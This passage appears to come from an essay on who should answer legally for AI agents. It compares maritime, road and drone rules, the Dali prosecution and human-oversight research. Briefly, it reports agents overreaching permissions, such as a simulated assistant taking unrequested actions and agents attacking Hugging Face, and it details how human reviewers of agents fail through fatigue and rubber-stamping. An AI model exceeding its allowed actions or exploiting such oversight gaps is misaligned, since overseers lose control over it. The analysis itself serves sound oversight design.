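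If, for example, a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car stops in a safe place and proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor, who does not steer the car, can approve the manoeuvre if the car's data show that it is safe. The supervisor can also switch off the self-driving function at any time. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor orders it. If the connection fails, the car must put itself into a safe condition.

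German law normally makes the keeper pay for injuries without proof of fault, up to a limit, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. The arrangement proposed above for AI agents is similar, since a human can intervene but the deployer and its insurer pay. However, a driverless car must stop and request human input when it meets a problem it cannot solve lawfully, whereas the purchasing agent did not detect that it had a problem.

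### Drones in the United States

Since 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required each small commercial drone flight in the United States to have a "remote pilot in command", a role very like that of a ship's master. This pilot must hold a certificate and has final authority over the flight. The pilot must make sure that the drone would not unduly endanger anyone if control were lost. In an emergency, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary. One person may not command two drones at once without an FAA waiver.

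In August 2025 the FAA proposed a different system for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, such as those delivering parcels or inspecting power lines. Companies would apply for a permit or a certificate and be responsible for their own flights. Each would name an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety and security, and flight coordinators to watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

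This is because the pilot would have little left to do. Nobody flies the proposed drones by hand. They follow planned routes and avoid other aircraft automatically, so a pilot's certificate would mostly test skills the job no longer requires. But a flight coordinator who oversees many drones may have only seconds to understand why one is in trouble. Making the company responsible gives the injured person a better defendant, but it doesn't make the coordinator's task easier.

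### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must be named | Who appoints them | What they can order | What they risk | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | One or more human overseers, though not publicly | Deployer | Override or stop the system, within the authority the deployer gives | No penalty in the Act; the deployer risks a fine | Left to other laws |
| Singapore's framework | No particular human; a department or supervising agent will do | Deployer | Whatever the deployer decides | Nothing under the framework | Left to contracts and general law |
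| US AI AGENT Act (bill) | The provider, usually a firm | Provider registers itself | Changes to its own agents | Fines and loss of registration | Not settled |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | A human for each senior role | Firm, normally with a regulator's approval | How their part of the firm runs | Fine or ban | Firm |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | An authorised company, with a human answerable for safety information | Company applies and nominates the human | Company can change or withdraw the software | Company risks fines and loss of authorisation | Insurer first, then whoever was responsible |
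| German law on driverless cars | A human technical supervisor | Vehicle's keeper | Approve a manoeuvre or switch off self-driving | Liability for their own fault | Keeper and its insurer |
| US rules for small drones | A human remote pilot in command | Drone's operator | Everything about the flight | Fine or loss of certificate | Left mainly to state law |
| US proposal for longer drone flights | A company, with a human supervisor and flight coordinators | Company | Intervene in or end a flight | Company risks fines and loss of its permit | Left mainly to state law |

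### Why shipping keeps its master

Road and drone rules move responsibility towards companies as machines take over from drivers and pilots, but the MASS Code keeps a human master even when nobody is on board. Cost partly explains the difference. A large cargo ship and its cargo can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a master's salary is a minor expense, whereas a delivery company could hardly afford a pilot for every drone.

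Keeping a human in command makes more sense where that human has time to change the outcome. A person in a self-driving car may have a second or two to prevent a crash, which is not enough for someone who was reading. The master of a ship in open water often has several minutes, although a master commanding from ashore may have little more time than a motorist when the ship is in a crowded harbour.

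A ship's master is a professional with years of training, while a user-in-charge may be an ordinary car owner. Even when software steers the ship well, the master still has many other duties, such as rescuing people and refusing a commercial order that would endanger the ship, whereas a driver whose car drives itself has few duties left.

Treaties make shipping rules slow to change. The Law of the Sea Convention requires states to put every ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic similarly required every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since July 2022 an automated system that meets certain conditions has been able to satisfy that requirement. Governments could in principle agree on something similar for ships, so the treaties don't explain why a new, voluntary code keeps the master.

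The rules for ships, cars and drones are also more alike than they first appear. Shipping law already regulates companies as well as individuals, through the ISM Code and its designated person ashore. German rules for self-driving cars include a human supervisor, and the proposed drone rules include flight coordinators. All three sets of rules provide for a human who can intervene, but they differ on whether that person should be accountable for every movement the machine makes.

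Like drones, AI agents are numerous and fast. About 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, described by Davis Wright Tremaine. No human could have commanded each of them as a pilot commands a drone. That favours making a company responsible for what its agents do, with a named person who can stop them all at once. But the retailer's agents also operate under commercial pressure, as ships do, and someone must be able to decide that a saving is not worth the risk.

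Interface would apply the British approach to cars directly to agents, using five levels of autonomy. The advantage is that liability would depend on who has control. The user would bear most of the liability at the lowest two levels. Responsibility would begin to move to developers and integrators at the next two. Developers and providers would bear more of it at the highest level, where the agent decides and acts almost alone.

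The comparison with cars is weaker when the deployer sets the agent's limits. The owner of a self-driving car cannot rewrite its driving software, but the retailer can, within a few minutes, grant or revoke its purchasing agent's power to cancel orders. If liability simply shifted to the developer as an agent became more autonomous, a retailer could pay less by removing every human check, even though this would increase the supplier's risk.

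The British system avoids this partly because the government examines a vehicle and identifies the responsible company before anyone uses it. An equivalent for agents would require a company to apply for authorisation for stated tasks and permissions. In the purchasing-agent case, that company could be the Dutch integrator, which might test the agent for placing orders and for cancelling them with human approval. If the retailer then let the agent cancel orders without that approval, this use would fall outside the authorisation, and the retailer would again be responsible for the cancellations.

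## Personal penalties for masters, shore staff and executives

If the retailer is responsible for its agent's cancellations, it pays for them, and a regulator might fine it. A criminal court could also punish one of its employees. Courts normally punish employees only for their own wrongdoing, such as causing a death through carelessness or lying to investigators. Under some American laws, a manager can also be guilty simply for not preventing an offence they had the power to prevent. Prosecutors in Baltimore are now testing how far criminal law applies to a ship manager's office staff.

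### How the *Dali* hit the bridge

At about 1:30 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power twice while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Police stopped traffic in time, but nobody warned the seven road workers and the inspector still on the bridge, and six of the workers died.

The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traced the first blackout to one signal wire. A label around the end of the wire had kept the wire from going fully into its connector, and the wire came loose. A circuit breaker opened, the steering pumps and the engine's cooling pumps stopped, and the main engine shut down automatically. The NTSB believed somebody had misplaced the label when the ship was built, according to KSL's *Misplaced wire label, other mishaps likely caused collision, Baltimore bridge collapse*.

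The *Dali*'s first blackout lasted 58 seconds. Power then failed again because two generators were getting their fuel through a flushing pump, which is meant for cleaning fuel pipes during maintenance. The pump had no backup and did not restart automatically after a blackout. It had caused a blackout in port the day before. The NTSB called this use of the pump inappropriate. It also found that Synergy, the ship's manager, had supervised its ships inadequately because it had not stopped crews from using flushing pumps this way on the *Dali* and at least one other ship.

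The NTSB, however, formally listed the loose wire as the probable cause, not the pump. It added that the crew had little time to recover because the ship was so close to the bridge, and that the bridge lacked protection against large ships. Maryland's transport authority never did a recommended assessment that would have shown a collapse risk almost 30 times the accepted threshold.

### The criminal case

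On 12 May 2026 a federal court unsealed an indictment against two Synergy companies, one in Singapore and one in India, and Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, the *Dali*'s technical superintendent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted*, the charges include conspiracy, causing the six deaths, wilfully failing to tell the Coast Guard about a known hazard, obstructing the NTSB's investigation and making false statements. The companies also face pollution charges.

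Prosecutors allege that the defendants relied on the flushing pump, and that with the proper pumps the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge. They also allege that Nair lied when he told the NTSB he did not know about the pump. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Indicts Operator and Supervisor of Dali on Multiple Criminal Charges* (2026) also reports an allegation that someone removed references to the pump from documents.

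None of this has been proved. In its *Statement in Response to DOJ Indictment Relating to MV DALI* (2026), Synergy accuses the Justice Department of "criminalising a tragic accident" and says the pump was irrelevant to the accident's cause. *US indicts Synergy and Dali superintendent over Baltimore bridge collapse* reports that the company blames the loose wire on a hidden defect left by the manufacturer. Nair's lawyer told reporters that his client "certainly did not cause" the accident, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

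The NTSB's findings do not fully support either side. The pump caused the second blackout, so it is hard to call it irrelevant. But the main engine had already shut down after the first blackout, and the prosecution still has to prove that uninterrupted power would have restored enough control for the ship to miss the pier. The obstruction charges do not require that proof, because if Nair knew about the pump and lied, that would be a crime even if the pump made no difference.

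In June prosecutors also charged the chief engineer, Karthikeyan Deenadayalan, and agreed to defer his prosecution. Under such agreements, charges are typically dropped if the defendant meets conditions such as giving testimony, according to the Associated Press' *Cargo ship's chief engineer charged in 2024 Francis Scott Key bridge collapse* (2026). *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Deenadayalan admitted he knew the fuel arrangement on the *Dali* and two sister ships was unsafe and did not report it to the Coast Guard. He also said that Nair had told him to send the charterer a "convincing" email about the *Dali*'s fuel consumption, to avoid drawing attention to the pump. This could be important evidence, but Deenadayalan may avoid conviction by cooperating.

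The companies pleaded not guilty on 31 July, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026). The judge set the trial for 4 October 2027 and said he would not postpone it. Nair may not attend, because prosecutors believe he is in India (MarineLink's *US Indicts Two Foreign Operators, Shoreside Superintendent* (2026)). India has often been slow to extradite prominent suspects to the United States, according to The Week (2026). The most serious charge against Nair carries up to ten years in prison.

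In June 2026, 14 seafarers and other Synergy employees within the court's reach were waiting in Baltimore hotels as witnesses, on their salaries and an allowance of $48 a day. Four had not left the United States since the accident, according to The Maritime Executive's *Crews of Dali and MSC Elsa 3 Ask Courts for Release*.

### Who has paid

Synergy and the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, asked a court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million under the 1851 Act, but they have since agreed to pay Maryland alone more than fifty times that amount.

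| Claimant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US government | Settled in 2024 for more than $100 million |
| State of Maryland | Settled in May 2026 for $2.25 billion |
| Families of the six workers | Settled in May 2026 for undisclosed sums |
| Businesses and dockworkers who lost income | Judge dismissed most remaining claims on 25 August 2026 |
| City, county and cargo owners | Some claims for physical damage can continue |

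Maryland's settlement would not pay for a new bridge. *Federal prosecutors charge ship operator and employee* (Kunzelman and White, 2026) puts the cost of one at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2026) explains that the state took the companies' resources and insurance limits into account. The state still intends to pursue the shipbuilder, Hyundai, and the companies may eventually recover some of their money, according to WCBM.

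The settlements with the families came days before the civil trial was to begin, and the judge postponed it indefinitely (Kunzelman, 2026, *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*). In August he applied a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally bars people from recovering purely financial losses when the damaged property belongs to someone else. A dockworker who lost wages because the bridge blocked the port therefore could not recover them, but the city could still claim for its water main beneath the river. By then the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the original 54 claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*.

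None of the civil settlements contains an admission of wrongdoing (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). The companies have paid billions of dollars, but no court has decided what their managers knew. The criminal trial may be the first public test of that question.

### The captain and the office

Courts have usually found it easier to punish captains than shore staff or executives. In January 2012 Captain Francesco Schettino took the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* close to the Italian island of Giglio and hit a rock. He delayed the evacuation and left while passengers were still on board, and 32 people died. An Italian court sentenced him to 16 years in prison for manslaughter, causing a shipwreck and abandoning ship.

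Roberto Ferrarini, the company's crisis coordinator ashore, spoke to Schettino repeatedly by telephone that night. Prosecutors accused him of playing down the accident and delaying the response. He accepted a sentence of two years and ten months in a plea bargain, and the company settled its own part of the criminal case for 1 million euros. The gap between the two men's sentences is partly reasonable, since only Schettino chose the route. The case also shows that a court can convict someone ashore for what he did by telephone.

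The American crime of seaman's manslaughter dates from 1838, when steamboat boilers often exploded. A captain, engineer or other person working on a ship can go to prison for up to ten years if their misconduct, negligence or inattention to duty causes a death. Most courts have not required prosecutors to prove anything worse than simple carelessness, as they must for ordinary manslaughter.

The same law covers owners and charterers. But if the owner is a company, its executives are guilty only if they were in charge of running the ship and "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the neglect. A careless captain can therefore be convicted when an equally careless executive cannot. The death charges against Nair appear to rest on this law, and his lawyers may well dispute how it applies to a superintendent employed by a manager.

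The diving boat *Conception* burned at anchor off California in 2019 while 33 passengers and a crew member slept below deck, and all 34 died. The captain, Jerry Boylan, had not posted the night watchman that the rules required, and he was the first to jump overboard. A judge threw out the original charge because it did not allege gross negligence, but prosecutors charged him again. A jury convicted him in 2023, and he received four years in prison. The NTSB had attributed the disaster to the company's failure to supervise its boats, but prosecutors never charged the owners.

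Courts sometimes punish shore staff. After a Staten Island ferry hit a pier in 2003 and eleven people died, New York's director of ferry operations pleaded guilty to seaman's manslaughter. He had failed to enforce a rule requiring two pilots in the wheelhouse, and went to prison for a year and a day. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter over the eleven deaths and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. But an appeal court ruled that the seaman's manslaughter law did not cover the two BP supervisors who had overseen the well, because they were not responsible for running the rig as a vessel, and neither went to prison.

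### Masters in prison after oil spills

After an oil spill, the master is often the only person the coastal state can arrest. The tanker *Prestige* began to break up off Spain in November 2002. Its master, Apostolos Mangouras, asked for shelter, but the authorities ordered the ship out to sea. It sank six days after the first damage and polluted a long stretch of coast. Spain jailed Mangouras for 83 days, until the ship's insurer paid bail of 3 million euros. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted that sum as proportionate, given the scale of the damage.

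In 2013 a Spanish court acquitted Mangouras, the master of the Prestige, of causing the pollution. It also acquitted the official who had ordered the tanker away from the coast. In 2016 the Supreme Court reversed Mangouras's acquittal and sentenced him, then in his eighties, to two years in prison for recklessness. The conviction had some basis, because he had accepted a ship in poor condition, but the decision that did most to spread the oil was probably not his.

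In December 2007, a crane barge broke loose from its tug and hit the tanker *Hebei Spirit*, which was anchored off South Korea. The tanker spilled more than 10,000 tonnes of oil. A court acquitted its master, Jasprit Chawla, and its chief officer, Syam Chetan, but an appeal court sentenced them to 18 and 8 months in prison, respectively, partly for how they had responded to the spill. The Supreme Court overturned the prison sentences in April 2009, but the two men had been unable to go home for about a year and a half.

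### The responsible corporate officer

American food and drug law, by contrast, reaches executives more easily than captains. Joseph Dotterweich ran a small company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. Some of the drugs it shipped were mislabelled or weaker than they should have been. Nobody showed that Dotterweich knew about the shipments, but a jury convicted him, though it could not agree on a verdict against his company.

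The Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Shipping adulterated or misbranded drugs was a minor offence that required no knowledge of wrongdoing, and it extended to everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that managers could at least find out about a danger, whereas customers could not protect themselves. The dissenting justices replied that guilt should be personal and that Congress had not clearly abandoned that principle.

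*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the rule to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and wrote to him about Baltimore. Park consulted a company lawyer, who told him that the vice-president in charge of Baltimore was dealing with the problem. In March 1972 the inspectors still found signs of rodents there. Park was fined $250.

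The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution must first prove that the company committed the offence, in this case by storing food where rats could contaminate it. It must then prove that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough. Park could delegate the cleaning, but after Philadelphia he had reason to doubt that the people he relied on were doing it properly.

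An executive can argue in his defense that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The standard is demanding, because managers must look for violations as well as respond to them, but they are not required to do the impossible.

Most penalties under this doctrine have been small, but in 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after a large salmonella outbreak. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The doctrine also applies under some environmental laws, but American courts do not use it for crimes in general. Courts could not apply Park's test to an AI agent without a law that created a suitable offence.

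### Does the threat make people careful?

The usual argument for personal penalties is that shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but a manager has to serve a prison sentence himself. This argument is stronger for shore staff than for masters. The master of *El Faro* was already risking his life by sailing near a hurricane, so the threat of prison could hardly have given him much more reason to be careful. A superintendent who leaves an unsuitable pump in service faces no physical danger from that decision.

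The Senior Managers Regime offers only weak evidence that personal accountability changes habits, and research on corporate crime gives little support for relying on punishment alone. Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues reviewed that research in 2016 and found the clearest effects where regulators combined several measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties. The same seems plausible for ships, because a penalty that almost nobody expects to receive is easier to ignore than an inspector who visits every year.

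Critics reply that the fear of prosecution makes people hide problems. Seafarers' Rights International, a research centre in London, surveyed 3,480 seafarers in 2011 and 2012, and 46 per cent said they would be reluctant to cooperate fully with accident investigators. People may act differently after an accident than they say they would in a survey, but the *Dali*'s crew did refuse to testify in the civil case, invoking their right not to incriminate themselves. Their refusal may have protected them, but it left the families with less information.

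Yet Deenadayalan admitted to keeping silent about a danger that he knew of before the accident and was legally required to report. Lawmakers can punish that kind of silence without punishing honest mistakes. American aviation has taken a similar approach since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid an FAA penalty, although crimes and accidents are excluded.

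It is harder to tell whether personal penalties drive away good candidates. The *Hebei Spirit* case angered seafarers' unions around the world, but pay and months away from home, among many other things, also affect whether people go to sea. Penalties probably deter good candidates most when the job carries little authority. People with other offers can refuse such a job, which leaves it to those who need the money or do not know about the penalty.

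Punishing an individual can also distract from the company. The *Conception*'s owners faced no charges, and the 1 million euros Costa paid was trivial compared with the cost of the ship. But prosecutors can pursue both, as they did when they charged Synergy and its superintendent. The main weakness is a law that requires less proof to convict a captain than to convict the people who decided how many crew he had and what equipment they used.

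### Park's test for an AI agent

Suppose a country made it an offence for a deployer to let an AI agent cancel a supplier's orders because of a false report, even if nobody was careless. The German retailer would commit this offence when its purchasing agent misread the full sailing. Prosecutors would then consider charging the named person.

In one version, this person can stop the agent at any time and can require it to ask before cancelling orders. Two weeks earlier, the named person heard about the integrator's warning and asked the IT department, which replied that it was dealing with the matter, and nobody checked. On Park's test, the named person would probably be guilty, because they had the authority to prevent the cancellations and simply relied on the IT department's assurance. They might be guilty even if the warning had never reached them, since a court could ask why they had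 no arrangement for receiving such warnings.

A person who can stop the agent cannot always prevent the harm. If a faulty update arrived at midnight and the agent cancelled every order within a second, the named person could argue that nobody could have acted in time. That defence would be much weaker if the agent took forty minutes to cancel 300 orders, because the named person could have saved most of them. It would fail if the named person could easily have limited the agent's permissions the day before.

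In the other version, the named person has an impressive title, but only the buying director can stop the agent or change its permissions. The named person warns the director in writing, and the director does nothing. Under Park's test, the named person should be acquitted, because they had no authority to correct the fault and did what they could. The director is the one at risk, and the retailer could not prevent that by putting somebody else's name on a form, because the court would look at who actually had the authority.

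If the named person had received the warning and deleted it, the result would be less certain. They could have passed it on, but the director might have ignored it anyway. A separate offence of concealing a serious warning would deal with this more directly. In 2022 an American jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach. He was on trial for the concealment, not for letting the hackers in, and was sentenced to three years' probation.

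In cases involving AI agents, prison should be reserved for people who conceal a danger, lie to investigators or knowingly disable a safeguard. A named person who had real authority and did not use it could face a modest fine under Park's test. The law should give named persons a defence if they reported the fault promptly and used whatever powers they had. A jury's decision to blame an employee should not let the retailer escape conviction, as Dotterweich's company did.

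## When the named person cannot control the agent

A named person may have the legal power to stop an agent but be unable to do so in time. For example, someone who oversees twenty agents could have a stop button and the board's full support, yet learn that an agent wrongly cancelled an order only when the supplier calls.

### What control requires

Leite Neves da Luz thinks remotely commanded ships risk a capability gap more than a responsibility gap. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly be blamed. In a capability gap, a person is responsible under the rules but lacks the means to do the job. Appointing someone cannot close a capability gap and may hide it, because the organisation chart then looks complete.

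He finds four conditions for real control in the MASS Code: information the master can understand, enough time to act on it, clear lines of authority, and records that let investigators judge whether intervention was possible. He discusses the override together with time, but it is worth listing separately because a person can have enough time to act and still have an override that does not work.

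For the retailer's night manager, information means seeing that the agent is trying to cancel 300 orders because of one unchecked report, not just seeing a request to approve action 4417. Time means the agent waits for the manager's answer. Authority means the manager can refuse without ringing the buying director. The means to intervene is a switch that cuts the agent's access to the ordering system. If any one is missing, the other three are of little use.

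### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, a human operator can take the blame despite having had little power to control the failure, and that this protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the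 accident mainly on human error, although managers had ignored the clogged filters that began it.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot returned control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air then became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on other aircraft.

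Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and automatic braking that might have helped was switched off. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while Uber faced no criminal charges.

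Elish acknowledges that the people in these cases made serious mistakes. The safety driver, for example, was looking down shortly before the crash. She objects that their mistakes drew attention away from those of designers, managers and regulators. Her cases concern public blame, mostly in the United States, and she chose them to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often this happens.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time they reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on the cause and traced it to the manufacturer. The technicians had seen no sign of an overdose except their patients' pain. Naming one person for each agent makes it easier to accuse someone quickly, so a company that has done this should examine the whole system before saying who was at fault.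 Under Park's test, the named person could argue in court that they were powerless to prevent the harm, but an employer or a newspaper would not have to consider that defence.

### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Some employees already answer for AI decisions they cannot change. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems at work, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors received suggestions and made the final decision, but the bank staff had to tell customers about loan decisions that a system had made and that they often could not explain.

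Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". The workers were accountable for decisions without having matching authority over them. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan, and could only apologise. Others knew of customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical bills or a natural disaster, but the system gave staff little opportunity to record this or ask for an exception.

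In the management group, a recruiting director said that colleagues usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that choosing anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending". The retailer would face the same danger, because a night manager who stops the agent has to write a report about the empty shelves, while one who approves its requests has to write a report only if something goes wrong.

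Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Each kind of AI role also came from a different industry, so some of the differences between roles may be due to the industry, such as hospitals or banking. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports a similar finding from a multi-year field study by Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Workers had to defend AI decisions they had not made. If the conversations in which they did so stopped teaching them anything, having to justify the decisions tended to push them into accepting them.

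The bank staff knew which decision they were explaining, but the person named for an agent may not. In an agent's workflow, one model may draft a plan, another may look up data, and a tool may then carry out a transaction. SmarterArticles describes a framework in the journal *Digital Society* in which moral responsibility diminishes with each step, a "responsibility cascade". The argument is conceptual rather than based on measurement, but it fits the purchasing-agent case, where a report that a sailing was full was recorded as a failed delivery and then led to a cancellation.

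*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) accepts that a user cannot reasonably be expected to audit agents several steps down such a chain. It proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. An agent cannot pay damages, so the firm behind it would have to take on the liability. For the retailer, the duty to stop and ask is the more useful part of the proposal, provided that someone has time to answer.

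### How much one person can check

Suppose one person oversees twenty agents, each of which takes 30 consequential actions an hour, and reviewing an action takes one minute. The agents take 600 actions an hour, but the person can review at most 60, or a tenth of them.

If 0.5 per cent of the actions are faulty, the agents make three faulty actions an hour. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of all actions will see 0.3 of these an hour on average and, if they spot 80 per cent of the faults they see, will catch 0.24, or about one every four hours. Over an eight-hour night, the reviewer stops about two of the 24 faulty actions.

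*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) makes the general argument that once agents produce decisions needing approval much faster than a human can properly understand them, reviewers stop judging the decisions and start approving them based on easily read signals, such as a green tick from an automated test. Adding more automated tests can make this worse, because it gives a hurried reviewer more ticks to rely on. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate the threshold at which this happens. At ten times a reviewer's capacity, though, the retailer would surely be past it.

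Choosing which actions to review by risk prevents more of the loss. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Suppose a tenth of the agents' actions are high-risk, such as cancellations and large payments, and the reviewer checks only those, 60 an hour. If these actions are no more likely to be faulty than the rest, the reviewer still catches only 0.24 faults an hour, but they are the expensive ones. If a high-risk fault costs 10,000 euros and any other costs 100, the expected loss without review is 3,270 euros an hour. Random checks would prevent about 260 euros of that, and checking the high-risk actions would prevent 2,400.

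If the high-risk group contains half of all faults, the reviewer catches 1.2 faults an hour, five times as many as before. This improvement depends on a good sorting rule. An agent that cancels 300 small orders one by one could stay below a per-order limit, so the rule must also count the total.

### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The 80 per cent figure is probably too high. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases they got wrong, they gave four or five out of five for their confidence that the code met every requirement.

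The time participants spent on a task distinguished success from failure much better than their confidence did. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. Even so, a reviewer who needed 10.8 minutes per action could check fewer than six actions an hour, under 1 per cent of the number the twenty agents take in that time.

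Long runs of routine requests make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Once in each session, the vendor running the study replaced an ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6 per cent refused it, but the refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting software that approves commands automatically, and the testers had less reason to care because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss, and a reviewer on the retailer's night shift would reach 50 requests within the first hour.

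Wrong advice can also mislead experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

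Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathologists to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. The 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, which lowers the percentage. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0 per cent of the time, against 3.9 per cent for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from wrong advice. The retailer could copy this by showing the night manager the transport report and asking what to do before revealing the agent's proposal.

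Rejecting a request should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort.

The table applies the two detection rates from the programming experiments to the twenty agents. It keeps the review time at one minute, which makes the reviewers in the middle column look better than they are.

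| Who reviews what | Faults caught per hour at 80% | At 39% | At 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, a random tenth of actions | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| One person, all high-risk actions, which contain half the faults | 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Ten people, every action | 2.40 | 1.17 | 0.41 |

One attentive person who checks the right actions catches about three times as many faults as ten tired people who check everything. Hiring more reviewers is therefore a poor remedy if they all face a constant stream of similar requests.

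Many users stop reviewing an agent's approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests because they were tired or short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that the named person trusted the agent, and even weaker evidence that they had checked it.

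### Setting limits instead of reviewing actions

A defender of naming one person can reply that nobody expects that person to review every action, just as a ship's master does not approve each movement of the rudder. The named person could decide what the agents may do, how many may run at once, how many people watch them and when they must stop. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend something similar, making a person responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system instead of each approval.

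Some evidence suggests that people judge larger questions more carefully. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but users who reject this many are probably reading them.

Batch review also suits agents because one error can lead to many bad actions. The arithmetic above assumes that faults are independent, but the purchasing agent's 300 cancellations all came from one misread report. Reviewing them one at a time would take five hours. Checking whether the sailing was really full, and whether a later one had space, might take ten minutes and would save every order.

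Limits do not work if they only send each decision back to a human. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or reject each action blocked about 60 per cent of those seven, while people who set rules in advance blocked about 40 per cent. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

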